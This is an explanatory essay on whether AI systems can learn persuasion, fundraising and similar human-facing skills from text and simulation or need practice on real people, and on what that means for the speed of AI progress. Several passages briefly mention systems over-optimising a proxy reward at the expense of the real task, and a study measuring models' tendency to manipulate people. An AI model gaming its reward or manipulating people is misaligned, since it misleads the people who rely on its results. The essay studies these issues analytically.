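# AI skills that may be learnable only through interaction with real people

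## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Success in persuading, negotiating, teaching, selling and managing depends on how another person responds. AI developers train their systems largely on written text and on tasks that a computer can score. Researchers disagree about whether such training can produce a good negotiator or teacher, or whether a system has to practise on real people. If it does, that requirement could limit how fast AI as a whole improves.

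Suppose an AI fundraiser has read every fundraising manual, the appeal letters of a thousand charities and the psychology of giving, but has never asked anyone for money. One view is that the reading has already taught it most of what a fundraiser knows, so its first call to a donor will go well. Another is that it has learned to talk about fundraising but can learn the skill itself only by asking, being refused and asking differently. David Hugh-Jones raises the same doubt in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), on the blog Wyclif's Dust, about models that play the part of a senior software developer without ever having met a client.

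### How language models learn

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the model predict huge amounts of existing text and adjust its internal numerical settings, the weights, to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one such model was given the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with fragments of loosely related web text. Further training, called post-training,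 shapes the model's behaviour so that it answers the question and stops.

Post-training usually begins with good answers for the model to imitate. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score (the reward) and shifts towards actions that score higher. A great deal then hangs on where the score comes from. In mathematics and coding a program can check the answer, so a system can make millions of attempts with nobody watching. No program can check a letter asking for a donation. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a person would give. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to give each response a number *r* such that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

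probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two letters have equal scores, the probability is one half, and a lead of two points raises it to about 0.88. The system under training then writes letters, and the reward model scores them without a person needing to read any. Lambert calls this kind of reward a proxy at best, meaning a quick measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. If a system trains against a proxy for too long, its proxy score keeps improving while its performance on the real task gets worse.

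For the fundraiser, the proxy is two steps away from the money, because the reward model predicts what a rater would prefer and the rater is not the donor. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish rewards based on an expert's prejudgement from "grounded" rewards, which measure what an action led to. Other people's reactions can be grounded rewards too. If someone eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty, that report is a grounded reward, but an expert's mark for the recipe is not. Similarly, a donor's cheque is a grounded reward for an appeal letter, while a consultant's opinion of the letter is prejudgement.

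Developers can also have a system practise with a simulated user, a program that plays the human side of a conversation and is usually another language model. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, describe two ways to make one: instruct an ordinary model to act as a user, or train a model on logs of real conversations to predict what the users typed next. The assistant then talks with the simulator over several turns, and the reward comes from a separate judging model or, in their own design, from a rating that the simulator produces before each reply. They added the rating because real users often don't say what they think of an answer. Someone who notices that an answer is incomplete, for example, may just rephrase the question. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), people are harder to simulate than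 other environments because they behave partly at random, follow their own preferences and leave much of what they want unsaid. The difference between a system's performance with simulated users and with real ones is called the sim-to-real gap.

In self-play, a system trains against or alongside copies of itself. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites as the model for fast learning in artificial environments. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that most self-play with language models has stayed in areas such as code and mathematics, where automatic checks exist. The rules of chess also determine who won, but when two copies of the fundraiser rehearse an appeal, no rule determines whether a real donor would have given.

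### Human-facing skills and live interaction

A human-facing skill is one whose success depends on how another person responds. The US occupational database O*NET has a broader category, social skills, which covers capacities for working with people to achieve goals. It includes persuasion, which the database's *Soft Skills Custom List* describes as changing people's minds or behaviour, so it fits the narrower definition. It also includes awareness of others' reactions, which doesn't fit because it can be tested without anyone responding to the system. For example, a system could read a transcript and explain why a donor lost interest, and an examiner could mark the explanation against a key. Many real tasks have some parts that depend on another person's response and others that don't. A program can check that the budget in a grant application adds up, but it can't check whether the panel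 will approve it.

Live interaction is an exchange in which a real person responds to what the AI system itself has said or done. A recording of a human fundraiser's phone call doesn't qualify, because the donor was responding to the fundraiser. Researchers call such material off-policy data, whereas on-policy data comes from the system currently being trained. A chat with a simulated donor doesn't qualify either, because no real person is responding. A real donor's reply to the system's email qualifies even if it takes three weeks, because "live" doesn't refer to speed here. Paid raters are a borderline case. They are real people responding to the system's own words, but they are judging a fundraising letter rather than being asked to donate.

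### Acquiring, measuring and adapting

Acquiring a skill, measuring it and adapting to a person are easy to confuse because all three can involve real people. A system acquires a skill when training enables it to do something it could not do before. Measuring the skill means finding out whether the system can do it. Adapting means adjusting to one particular person during a conversation, as when the fundraiser stops mentioning tax relief after noticing that a donor goes quiet each time it comes up.

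Measuring a human-facing skill nearly always requires human participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used a web application to randomly assign each arriving participant to an AI or to a human persuader who was logged in and waiting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in participants' beliefs and behavior, and assessed a model's tendency to manipulate separately from its success at it. Designs like these show what a model can do to people, but not how it acquired the ability. A model could have learned persuasion entirely from books and still need people present to demonstrate it.

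Difficulty measuring a skill can make it harder to acquire, because developers choose which version of a system to keep by testing them. A developer without access to real donors may not be able to tell which version of an AI fundraiser is better. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems improving themselves in isolation would raise their scores on their own tests without establishing whether the real skill had improved. Still, testing is much less demanding than teaching. A test needs one batch of conversations, which can all run at once, while learning from live feedback may need many batches, each of which has to wait for the one before.

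Adaptation requires live interaction, but it happens while someone is using the system and may not change the system lastingly. Silver and Sutton note that a system can adapt by changing its weights or "in-context", by drawing on what the conversation already contains while the weights stay fixed. An AI fundraiser with fixed weights that drops the subject of tax relief has adjusted to one donor and will start afresh with the next. It could have learned the general ability to adjust from text, which contains many examples of people reading one another's moods. So although good fundraisers do respond to the donor in front of them, this does not show that an AI has to train with donors to learn to do the same.

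### The argument in four premises

The capability loop is the cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The bottleneck argument holds that human-facing skills tie this loop to human speed, even after everything else in it runs automatically. Reed defends a wider version that covers most real-world skills, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects it. For human-facing skills the premises are:

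1. Some capabilities consist in affecting people.
2. Text, records and simulation cannot supply the feedback that a system needs to acquire those capabilities.
3. Live feedback comes at human speed, and neither computing power nor parallel conversations remove the wait.
4. The capability loop needs those capabilities to continue.

Premise 1 is close to a definition and few people dispute it. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Reed first argues that, for most tasks, the written record contains descriptions, commentary and advice but not the steps themselves. Negotiating and closing an investment round have no equivalent of public code archives. He suggests that training on what does exist is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary. He also doubts that simulation can supply what is missing, because people reveal many of their preferences only by acting on them, so a simulator can't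 copy those preferences in advance. Hugh-Jones explains the difficulty by pointing to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people show in practice and do not write down, and names negotiation, sales and management as skills that rely on it. He grants that some of it does get into text. For example, a regular reader of an internet forum picks up its culture without anyone spelling it out.

Premise 3 concerns waiting, which is a different matter from the amount of data. In the study behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people debated with an AI by text, and the median round took nine minutes and sixteen seconds. A thousand people could have held their rounds at the same moment, and each round would still have taken about nine minutes. Call one cycle of acting, collecting outcomes and updating the system a learning round, and the time between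 an action and the outcome that shows whether it worked the feedback delay. If each round has to wait for the last, then

total time ≥ number of learning rounds × (feedback delay + time to update the system)

Running conversations in parallel produces more outcomes per round, which may reduce the number of rounds, but it doesn't shorten the wait for those outcomes. Faster chips shorten only the time spent updating the model. Suppose the fundraiser needs twenty rounds. If donors decide by the end of a ten-minute call, the total wait is three hours and twenty minutes. If the outcome that matters is whether they are still giving a year later, the total wait is twenty years. The premise is therefore a serious obstacle only for the second version of the job. A developer could replace the slow outcome with a fast proxy, such as a pledge made on the phone, but would then be training the system to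 get pledges rather than lasting donors.

Some of the delay is social. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that gaining new knowledge about society will probably require interacting with people or experimenting on them, and that societies will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. They add that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately in each one.

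Premise 4 connects this to AI research. Transformer reports Reed's view that such research draws on skills including coordination across dozens of parallel research agendas. This coordination is human-facing if people do the research, because someone has to win them over, but it may not be if AI systems do it. It also matters whether the skill lies on the critical path, the chain of steps whose total length sets a project's minimum duration, because slowness in other steps doesn't delay the project.

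The conclusion fails if any one of the premises is false. If a program could judge a fundraising letter by checking some property of it, developers could train for fundraising as they train for code. If simulated donors or old recordings gave good enough feedback, a system could practice at computer speed. If real people's responses took only as long as a phone call, a system that needed them could learn from ten thousand people within hours. And if AI research can proceed without human-facing skills, the AI fundraiser may stay mediocre for years, but this would delay only charities and not the capability loop, because the systems that design its successors would keep improving.

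The premises also have to be true of the same skill. Teaching has slow feedback, and getting colleagues to agree on priorities may matter to a research laboratory, but slow feedback in one skill and importance in another don't show that any single skill meets all four conditions.

### How strong a claim premise 2 makes

"Cannot supply the feedback" can mean that live interaction is strictly necessary, so that no amount of text, recordings or simulation will ever produce the skill. For any given skill, a single system trained without live interaction would refute this if it did as well with real strangers as skilled people do. Developers update deployed systems with feedback from users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, so a tester would need the full training history to rule out live interaction.

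A milder claim is that live interaction is more efficient, and that other sources can reach the same level with more data, time or money. An AI fundraiser that succeeded after learning only from reading would not refute this claim. Testing it requires a comparison at equal cost. Two copies of one model could be trained with the same spending, one on live donors and the other on recordings and simulated donors, and then tried on new people. If the copy trained on live donors did no better, that would be evidence against the claim. Even if live practice proved more efficient, a developer with spare computing power might prefer to pay for the less efficient method to avoid waiting for live conversations.

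Live interaction may instead be needed only for the last part of the skill. Silver and Sutton hold a similar view about AI in general. They argue that imitating people makes a system competent at many tasks, but that rewards based on human prejudgement then limit its progress, because raters cannot credit a strategy whose merit they fail to see. If the same is true of the fundraiser, its results with real donors should level off as training without them grows, then rise again once live feedback begins. Results that never levelled off would count against this view. So would a plateau that persisted despite live feedback, since the limit might then be how much donors have to give. A system that couldn't do the basics without live practice would also contradict it, because more than the last part of the skill would be missing.

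For the capability loop, how much live interaction a system needs may matter more than whether it needs any. Forethought expects AI researchers to develop learning methods that need no more examples than a person does, and argues that a learning method carries over to new domains far better than a trained model does. With such a method, a system could need live practice but finish it in an afternoon. If the method is poor, live practice could limit developers to human speed even when it isn't strictly necessary, because it could be a thousand times more efficient than the alternatives.

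## Why acting might teach what reading cannot

If premise 2 is right, someone who owned a transcript of every conversation ever held but had never spoken to anyone would at first be bad at phoning donors for a charity, and more reading would not help. There are three main arguments for expecting this: the caller's own mistakes may lead to situations that the transcripts don't cover, good fundraisers may know things that nobody has put into words, and donors may have changed since the last transcript.

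### Slips and where they lead

Imitation learning means learning from a record of what an expert did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers train a system to predict the expert's next move in each recorded situation. Pretraining a language model on text is a special case. The weakness is that the records show only the situations experts get into. Suppose a system trained on transcripts of excellent fundraisers gets the name of a donor's late husband wrong, and she goes cold. Excellent fundraisers rarely make this mistake, so the transcripts contain little about how to respond. The system is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes the call even further from the ones it trained on. Researchers call this distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations a system trained on and the ones it meets.

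Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly such errors can compound. Let a conversation last T turns, let each turn cost at most 1 if it goes wrong, and let ε be the probability that the imitator errs in a situation the expert would have reached. Then

extra cost of pure imitation ≤ εT²

On each of the T turns, the imitator has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, that mistake spoils all the remaining turns, so the expected loss is at most about εT² turns. For a twenty-turn call and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.01 × 20² = 4. An imitator that is right 99% of the time in situations the expert encounters could therefore lose the equivalent of four turns out of twenty.

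Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, offered a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and an expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner got into. Developers add those answers to the training data and retrain the learner on everything collected so far, and then it acts again. The bound becomes

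extra cost with interactive correction ≤ uεT

where u is the most that one wrong turn can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert could smooth over the wrong name at once, u is about 1 and the bound for the same call is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. If one insult loses the donor for good, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back up to 4. Interactive correction therefore helps most with slips that someone skilled could repair.

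These figures are upper limits, correct only up to constants. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the previous one, and its formula gives about 1.9 mistakes in twenty turns at the same error rate. The two bounds also measure ε over different situations. In the second, ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which training must first bring down to 1%. DAgger's guarantee of doing so requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to T, so longer conversations would mean more of the waiting described in premise 3.

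Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the apparent advantage of interaction came from how earlier researchers had set up and analysed imitation. They studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the one language models use, which penalises a learner according to how improbable it rated the expert's actual choice. Minimising it amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole conversations. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a conversation then shrinks as the number of transcripts grows, however long the conversations are. A learner that seldom leaves the expert's path seldom needs to find its way back. The bound is

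shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of transcripts, R is the most reward a whole conversation can bring, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length T does not appear. For a call that ends in a gift or no gift, R is 1 at any length. If every turn earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than to its square. The reader has the largest n anyone could have.

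This reply holds only if the learner can represent the expert's strategy, uses the same weights at every turn (as language models do), and faces a total reward that stays within a fixed range. The strategy must also not become more complicated as conversations lengthen. When Foster and colleagues trained imitators to control a simulated walker and play an Atari game, longer tasks did not make them noticeably worse. Imitators that had to close nested brackets did get worse with length, because longer strings needed a more complicated expert. Experts who vary their behaviour, as any real fundraiser does, are also harder to copy. The imitator's shortfall then shrinks only with the square root of the number of transcripts, so halving it takes about four times as many. However, the same paper proves that interactive correction cannot improve on this rate in general.

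The first condition is the most likely to fail for the reader, because a fundraiser may have acted on a tone of voice or a note in the donor's file that the transcript leaves out. This is one form of the confounding that affects recorded conversations. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that when a learner can't represent the expert, errors from next-token prediction can grow with sequence length even if a good approximation was available. They also proved that the turn-by-turn training used in interactive imitation has the same limitation, so the failure of this condition doesn't by itself show that speaking would help.

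Interaction does help in some cases. A fundraiser may have five equally good ways to thank a donor and choose among them out of habit. A learner that copies the fundraiser has to reproduce that habit, but it can ignore the habit if it knows how well the call is likely to go after each possible remark, which researchers call the expert's value function. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner able to represent only the value function can match the expert, provided it can ask the expert what to do in situations its own actions lead to. With transcripts alone and no stronger assumptions, the data it needs grows with the number of possible situations or the complexity of the expert's strategies. In their control tasks, the interactive method's lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However,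 the number of questions their guarantee requires grows with the fifth power of the conversation's length.

Acting also lets a learner choose what to find out. Foster and colleagues construct a case in which one situation would immediately reveal which of two strategies the expert is following, but the expert never enters it. A learner working from transcripts therefore never sees that situation, while one that acts can enter it deliberately. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived. A more ordinary one might be bluntly asking a donor why they stopped giving, if no fundraiser had ever dared to ask.

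Distribution shift does occur in language models. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that models fixing software bugs drifted further from their teachers' behaviour as a task went on. They let the student model begin, switched to a stronger model partway, and trained the student on the stronger model's part. On a standard set of real bugs, this gave relative improvements of 14% and 13% over plain imitation for two sizes of student. Training on attempts the student had completed alone, even successful ones, could make it much worse, so the benefit came from correction rather than from acting itself. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a version of DAgger to beat the best alternative, which also trained students on their own attempts, by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage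 points. All these students learned from stronger models, which is where interaction is most likely to help, according to the theory. The experiments don't show how much a larger model would gain, or whether the gains extend to conversation.

An archive of every conversation includes the bungled ones, so the reader can study those too. In thousands of calls, someone got a name wrong. Usually the person who made the mistake continued the call, so the transcript doesn't show what an expert would have done. But sometimes a senior colleague took over from a trainee, and those transcripts have the same form as Lauffer and colleagues' training data, a weak start followed by an expert finish.

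### Knowledge that never gets into words

Even an AI that imitates perfectly can copy only what its training data contains. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) discusses the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's claim that we can know more than we can tell. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. If good fundraisers can't explain what they do either, their skill might be missing from the transcripts.

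But a transcript records what a fundraiser did, whether or not the fundraiser can explain it. In the 1980s, AI programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules. Those programs failed tests designed to expose tacit knowledge, according to Harry Collins (2024) in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. Neural networks learn from examples instead, and Collins, a sociologist who has studied tacit knowledge since the 1970s, considers this much closer to how people pick up a culture. So the reader may absorb a good deal that no fundraiser could put into a manual.

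Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which helps show what might still be missing. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what you need to hear. His example is an early type of laser. Scientists working from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead connecting it too long for the laser to work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, often without knowing why it mattered. The explanation eventually got into print. A complete archive of talk would contain much knowledge of this kind, since colleagues do tell newcomers things, but it could miss whatever everyone in the office does without comment.

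Somatic tacit knowledge involves the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle make both somatic and relational tacit knowledge explicit. Some of a fundraiser's skill on the phone is somatic, such as timing a pause. Transcripts usually leave this out, but audio would keep it, and a system that writes to donors doesn't need it.

Collective tacit knowledge is the sense of what is appropriate that people acquire by living in a group. Unlike a salute, which can be the same movement every time, a greeting has to change with the occasion, and the wrong one can seem hostile or like a joke. Collins believes that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". It is also the kind that skills for dealing with people seem to need most. It may be very local too. Wyclif's Dust asks whether what a town planner knows in Leeds would carry over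 to Bristol. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins's evidence establishes only facts about interaction between people, not a separate collective fact. This disagreement matters little here, because on either view people normally learn these things from one another, and neither view shows that a system that had only observed a great many conversations could not learn them too.

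Collins's own career is a partial test of how much someone can learn through talk. He distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialist's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to hold one's own in the specialists' conversation. He acquired the second over more than three decades with gravitational-wave researchers, as Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* recounts. In a test described in the blog post *Faking versus making*, Collins and a physicist answered the same questions by email without looking anything up, and other physicists could not reliably tell whose answers were whose. His 2024 paper claims that "language contains practice", meaning that enough immersion in a group's talk can stand in for doing what the group does. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) argues that an individual can learn a community's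 language without sharing its members' bodily form, in which case lacking a body would not prevent an AI that learns by reading from doing the same.

This supports learning by reading only up to a point. Collins learned a great deal about a practical craft through words, but he did so by talking with specialists, who could answer his questions and correct his misunderstandings. A fairer test of reading would use a second sociologist who read transcripts of all those conversations but took part in none of them. Being able to discuss a craft is also different from being able to practise it. A reader with interactional expertise could pass for a fundraiser at a fundraisers' conference and still fail to get a donation. That gap may be narrower in fundraising than in physics, since most of a fundraiser's work is talking.

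Collins's recent writing on language models is mostly about conversation they have no access to. In the 2024 paper he argues that learning from the internet is not socialisation, because a model has had no equivalent of the early upbringing that gives people their moral sense. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that experts form many judgements in conversation long before anyone writes them down. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper from the fringe of their field. They decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author and partly because of its style. They had learned to make such judgements in closed groups whose conversations are not available to language models. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts models' failures into 13 kinds and likewise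 attributes them mainly to the models' sources of information.

A system that can read every transcript doesn't have that problem. Collins and Thorne accept that a model able to follow speech could join a community of physicists and pick up understanding as Collins did. They expect it to need structured exposure, comparable to an apprenticeship, rather than a haphazard mass of talk. That would be a reason for developers to record more meetings and think harder about the order in which a system studies them, but not yet a reason to make it practise on donors.

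### Donors who learn

The imitation bounds assume that a remark draws the same range of replies when the learner uses it as it did when the records were made. This assumption can fail because people learn. Suppose the archive shows that the line "a supporter will double your gift if you give tonight" raised a lot of money for years, but donors have now heard it so often that they recognise it as a sales trick and hang up. A reader who copies the best fundraisers perfectly will fail with these donors, and reading more old transcripts will only make the reader more confident in the line.

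A successful AI fundraiser's methods could stop working sooner than a person's would, because it might make the same appeal to a million people in a week, and some of them would warn their friends. Transcripts from before its release can't show how donors respond once the appeal is widespread. Collins and Thorne describe a related delay in science, where new know-how keeps appearing in conversation before anyone writes it down.

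How much this matters depends on how fast people change, which the argument doesn't specify. Courtesy and an honest account of what the money will do probably date slowly, but a trick that works only while nobody recognises it should date faster. The archive would also contain many earlier sales lines that stopped working, so the reader might learn to predict when the next one will fail. The reader can also drop the doubling offer during the call if it annoys the donor.

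These replies reduce the need for recent data but don't remove it. Unlike the first two arguments, this one suggests a need that never ends, since donors keep learning after the reader has caught up. But the recent data could often come from someone else's calls. If human fundraisers' transcripts from last week show donors hanging up at the doubling offer, the reader can learn this from them. It has to make the calls itself only to learn how people respond to something nobody else has tried, or to the fact that the caller is an AI.

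### Whether the counterpart has to be a person

Even if the arguments succeed and the reader does have to practise, it doesn't necessarily have to practise on people. DAgger needs something to react to the learner's moves and something to supply the expert's answers, and the mathematics is the same whether or not either is human. Ross and colleagues tried it on two video games, using a human expert's answers for a racing game and a planning program's for Super Mario Bros. In the two studies of software agents, the agents benefited from interacting with a software environment and being corrected by a stronger language model, without any person taking part.

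In the reader's case, it is the donor who reacts, and a program could also play the donor. Premise 2 therefore holds only if no available program reacts to the reader's own remarks enough like a real donor for the practice to carry over.

Distribution shift alone gives little reason to believe that acting teaches what reading cannot. People often get names wrong, and the archive contains many reactions to that mistake, so a simulator trained on the archive might reproduce the reaction well. Simulated users make errors, but the imitation bounds don't imply that those errors are large.

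Tacit knowledge gives a somewhat better reason to think some skills require practice with real people. If something about donors has left no trace in text, a simulator built from text will lack it too, and an AI can't learn it from the simulator. But the simulator only has to reproduce how donors respond, not a fundraiser's skill at asking for money. Evidence that experts can't explain their own skill doesn't show that text is missing anything about donors' responses.

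The argument from change comes closest, because finding out how people have changed requires new data from real people. A simulator built from last year's transcripts imitates last year's donors. Yet keeping it current may require much less live interaction than the bottleneck argument implies. Developers could update the simulator each week from human fundraisers' calls and let the reader practise against it overnight. If the reader invents a new appeal, a few hundred real calls might be enough to update the simulator. Only the updates would have to wait for real calls, and the reader could practise at computer speed between them.

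## How people learn social skills from noisy feedback

When researchers follow people who talk to others for a living, they often find that years of further conversations add very little to their skill. Even so, people seem to learn social skills through practice, which accounts for much of Premise 2's appeal. Most employers would rather hire a salesperson who has made ten years of calls than one who has read ten books about selling. If the calls made that person good, an AI system might need calls too.

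### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who chose well under pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that intuition becomes reliable only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs consistently linked to particular outcomes, and the person must have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback. Fire commanders can learn to sense that a building is about to collapse because there are probably early signs. Public information gives traders no such cues for spotting underpriced shares, because the price already reflects any useful sign.

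Experience can teach people things that nobody has written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which no medical or nursing publication had mentioned. Researchers then built a course around these cues, so new nurses could start with what earlier nurses had to learn from real babies.

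The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if feedback is absent or biased, as Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains. Weather forecasting is a kind environment. A later paper, which Brooker (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, calls an environment kind when the setting where people learn something closely matches the setting where they apply it, so distribution shift can make an environment wicked.

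Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment involves an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. A fundraiser can make a milder version of this mistake. If she gives up early on donors who sound bored, they will rarely give, and each failure will seem to confirm that bored donors aren't worth her time.

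Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, examined why experienced people perform well in some occupations and badly in others. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors did badly. Performance tended to be good on tasks that repeat, give feedback and concern things that stay the same, and poor on decisions about human behaviour. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at only some parts of their jobs. Auditors, for instance, may handle accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly.

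By these criteria, persuasion, sales and management seem hard to learn from experience, but the lists mostly concern judging people rather than influencing them. A psychologist who can't predict which patients will relapse may still be good at helping each patient, partly because she can change her approach when something isn't working.

### How many conversations a small gain takes

Even where the cues are valid, chance can hide them. Suppose a salesperson closes 20% of her conversations and finds a new opening that would raise this to 22%. That is a tenth more sales, which any employer would want. To tell the two openings apart by counting sales, she needs this many conversations with each:

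n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.78) / (0.22 − 0.20)²

n = 7.84 × 0.3316 / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The 1.96 and 0.84 are conventional values that give her a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The terms in the second bracket measure how much a single conversation's result varies by chance. She needs about 13,000 conversations in all. At twenty a day and 250 working days a year, that would take more than two and a half years, and by then the product, the prices and the customers may have changed.

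If she relies on a shorter trial, she may well draw the wrong conclusion. After a hundred conversations with each opening, the worse one will be ahead about a third of the time.

Large improvements are much easier to detect, because doubling the gap between the rates cuts the number of conversations needed to about a quarter. Detecting a rise in her closing rate from 20% to 30% would take about 290 conversations with each method, or six weeks of work. An experienced person can therefore need years to tell whether a refinement helps, even though a beginner's serious mistakes show up quickly.

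This calculation treats each conversation as a single yes or no, but the salesperson also hears the customer hesitate, ask about delivery or change the subject. These reactions give her immediate feedback many times per call. They are imperfect proxies for a sale, because a customer who enjoys the conversation may still not buy. So she might quickly become better at keeping a conversation pleasant without becoming better at selling.

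### Therapists followed over years

Psychotherapy allows an unusually good test because some clinics measure patients' progress throughout treatment. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, used eighteen years of records from the counselling centre of a large US university to follow 170 therapists for an average of nearly five years each. Their 6,591 patients filled in a questionnaire on their symptoms, relationships and daily functioning before every session. The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations. With each additional year of a therapist's experience, that improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations, or about one fewer success for every 148 patients.

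The decline persisted when Goldberg and colleagues controlled for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, the therapist's age and several other factors. The centre assigned patients mostly by therapist availability, so experienced therapists probably didn't get systematically harder cases. But therapists gain experience as the years pass, and Goldberg and colleagues don't list calendar year among their controls. If students' problems became harder to treat over those eighteen years in ways the questionnaire missed, therapists would seem to get worse even if their skill hadn't changed. The study is therefore better evidence that therapists didn't noticeably improve than that they got worse.

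Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university clinic. They found largely no link between experience and outcomes, but they saw preliminary signs that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to get the same result. Needing fewer sessions benefits patients and insurers, but measuring improvement per patient would not show this.

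Noise is a bigger problem for therapists than for the salesperson. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, differences between therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. Therapists therefore typically differed from the average by about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 1.10 for patients. If an average therapist adopted a method that made her better than five out of six of her colleagues, the equivalent formula for averages shows that she would need to treat about 1,570 patients the old way and another 1,570 the new way to detect the change. The therapists in the study saw 39 patients on average, and none saw more than 360.

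Therapists may also mistake natural recovery for their own success. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had kept developing throughout their careers. Kahneman was similarly confident as a young Israeli army officer interviewing candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he stayed just as convinced that he understood each candidate.

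The American therapists did seem to improve on one outcome. As they gained years of experience, slightly fewer of their patients left after only one or two sessions. A patient who doesn't come back is quick, clear feedback, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict learning here. But the evidence is weak. The odds of leaving early fell by only about 2% a year, the trend wasn't statistically significant when Goldberg and colleagues measured experience by patients seen instead of years, and the German study largely found no such link.

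In *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014) argued that psychotherapy is a profession without demonstrated expertise, because they found no evidence that therapists' clinical decisions or results improve with time in practice. They attributed this to poor feedback, since most therapists never find out how their patients are doing six months after treatment ends.

Some critics of Tracey and colleagues proposed defining experts as therapists who follow the profession's agreed standards well. In *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2015), Tracey and colleagues replied that expertise must be judged by patients' results, and cited one pair of critics' own observation that an astrologer could be an expert by the other standard. In *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited* (2017), Hill, Spiegel and colleagues objected that much of the evidence against therapists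 came from tests of clinical judgement rather than from therapy itself. They also cited a study in which more experienced therapists had stronger working relationships with patients who didn't trust others easily, but not with patients who did. Experience may therefore help mainly with difficult people, and an average over all patients could hide this.

Hill and colleagues also suspect that some novices manage a "good enough" relationship with easier patients because they have been natural helpers since childhood. A small 1979 experiment by Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley fits this idea. Distressed students saw either experienced therapists or college professors known for their warmth, and the two groups of students improved about equally.

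### Teachers, negotiators and salespeople

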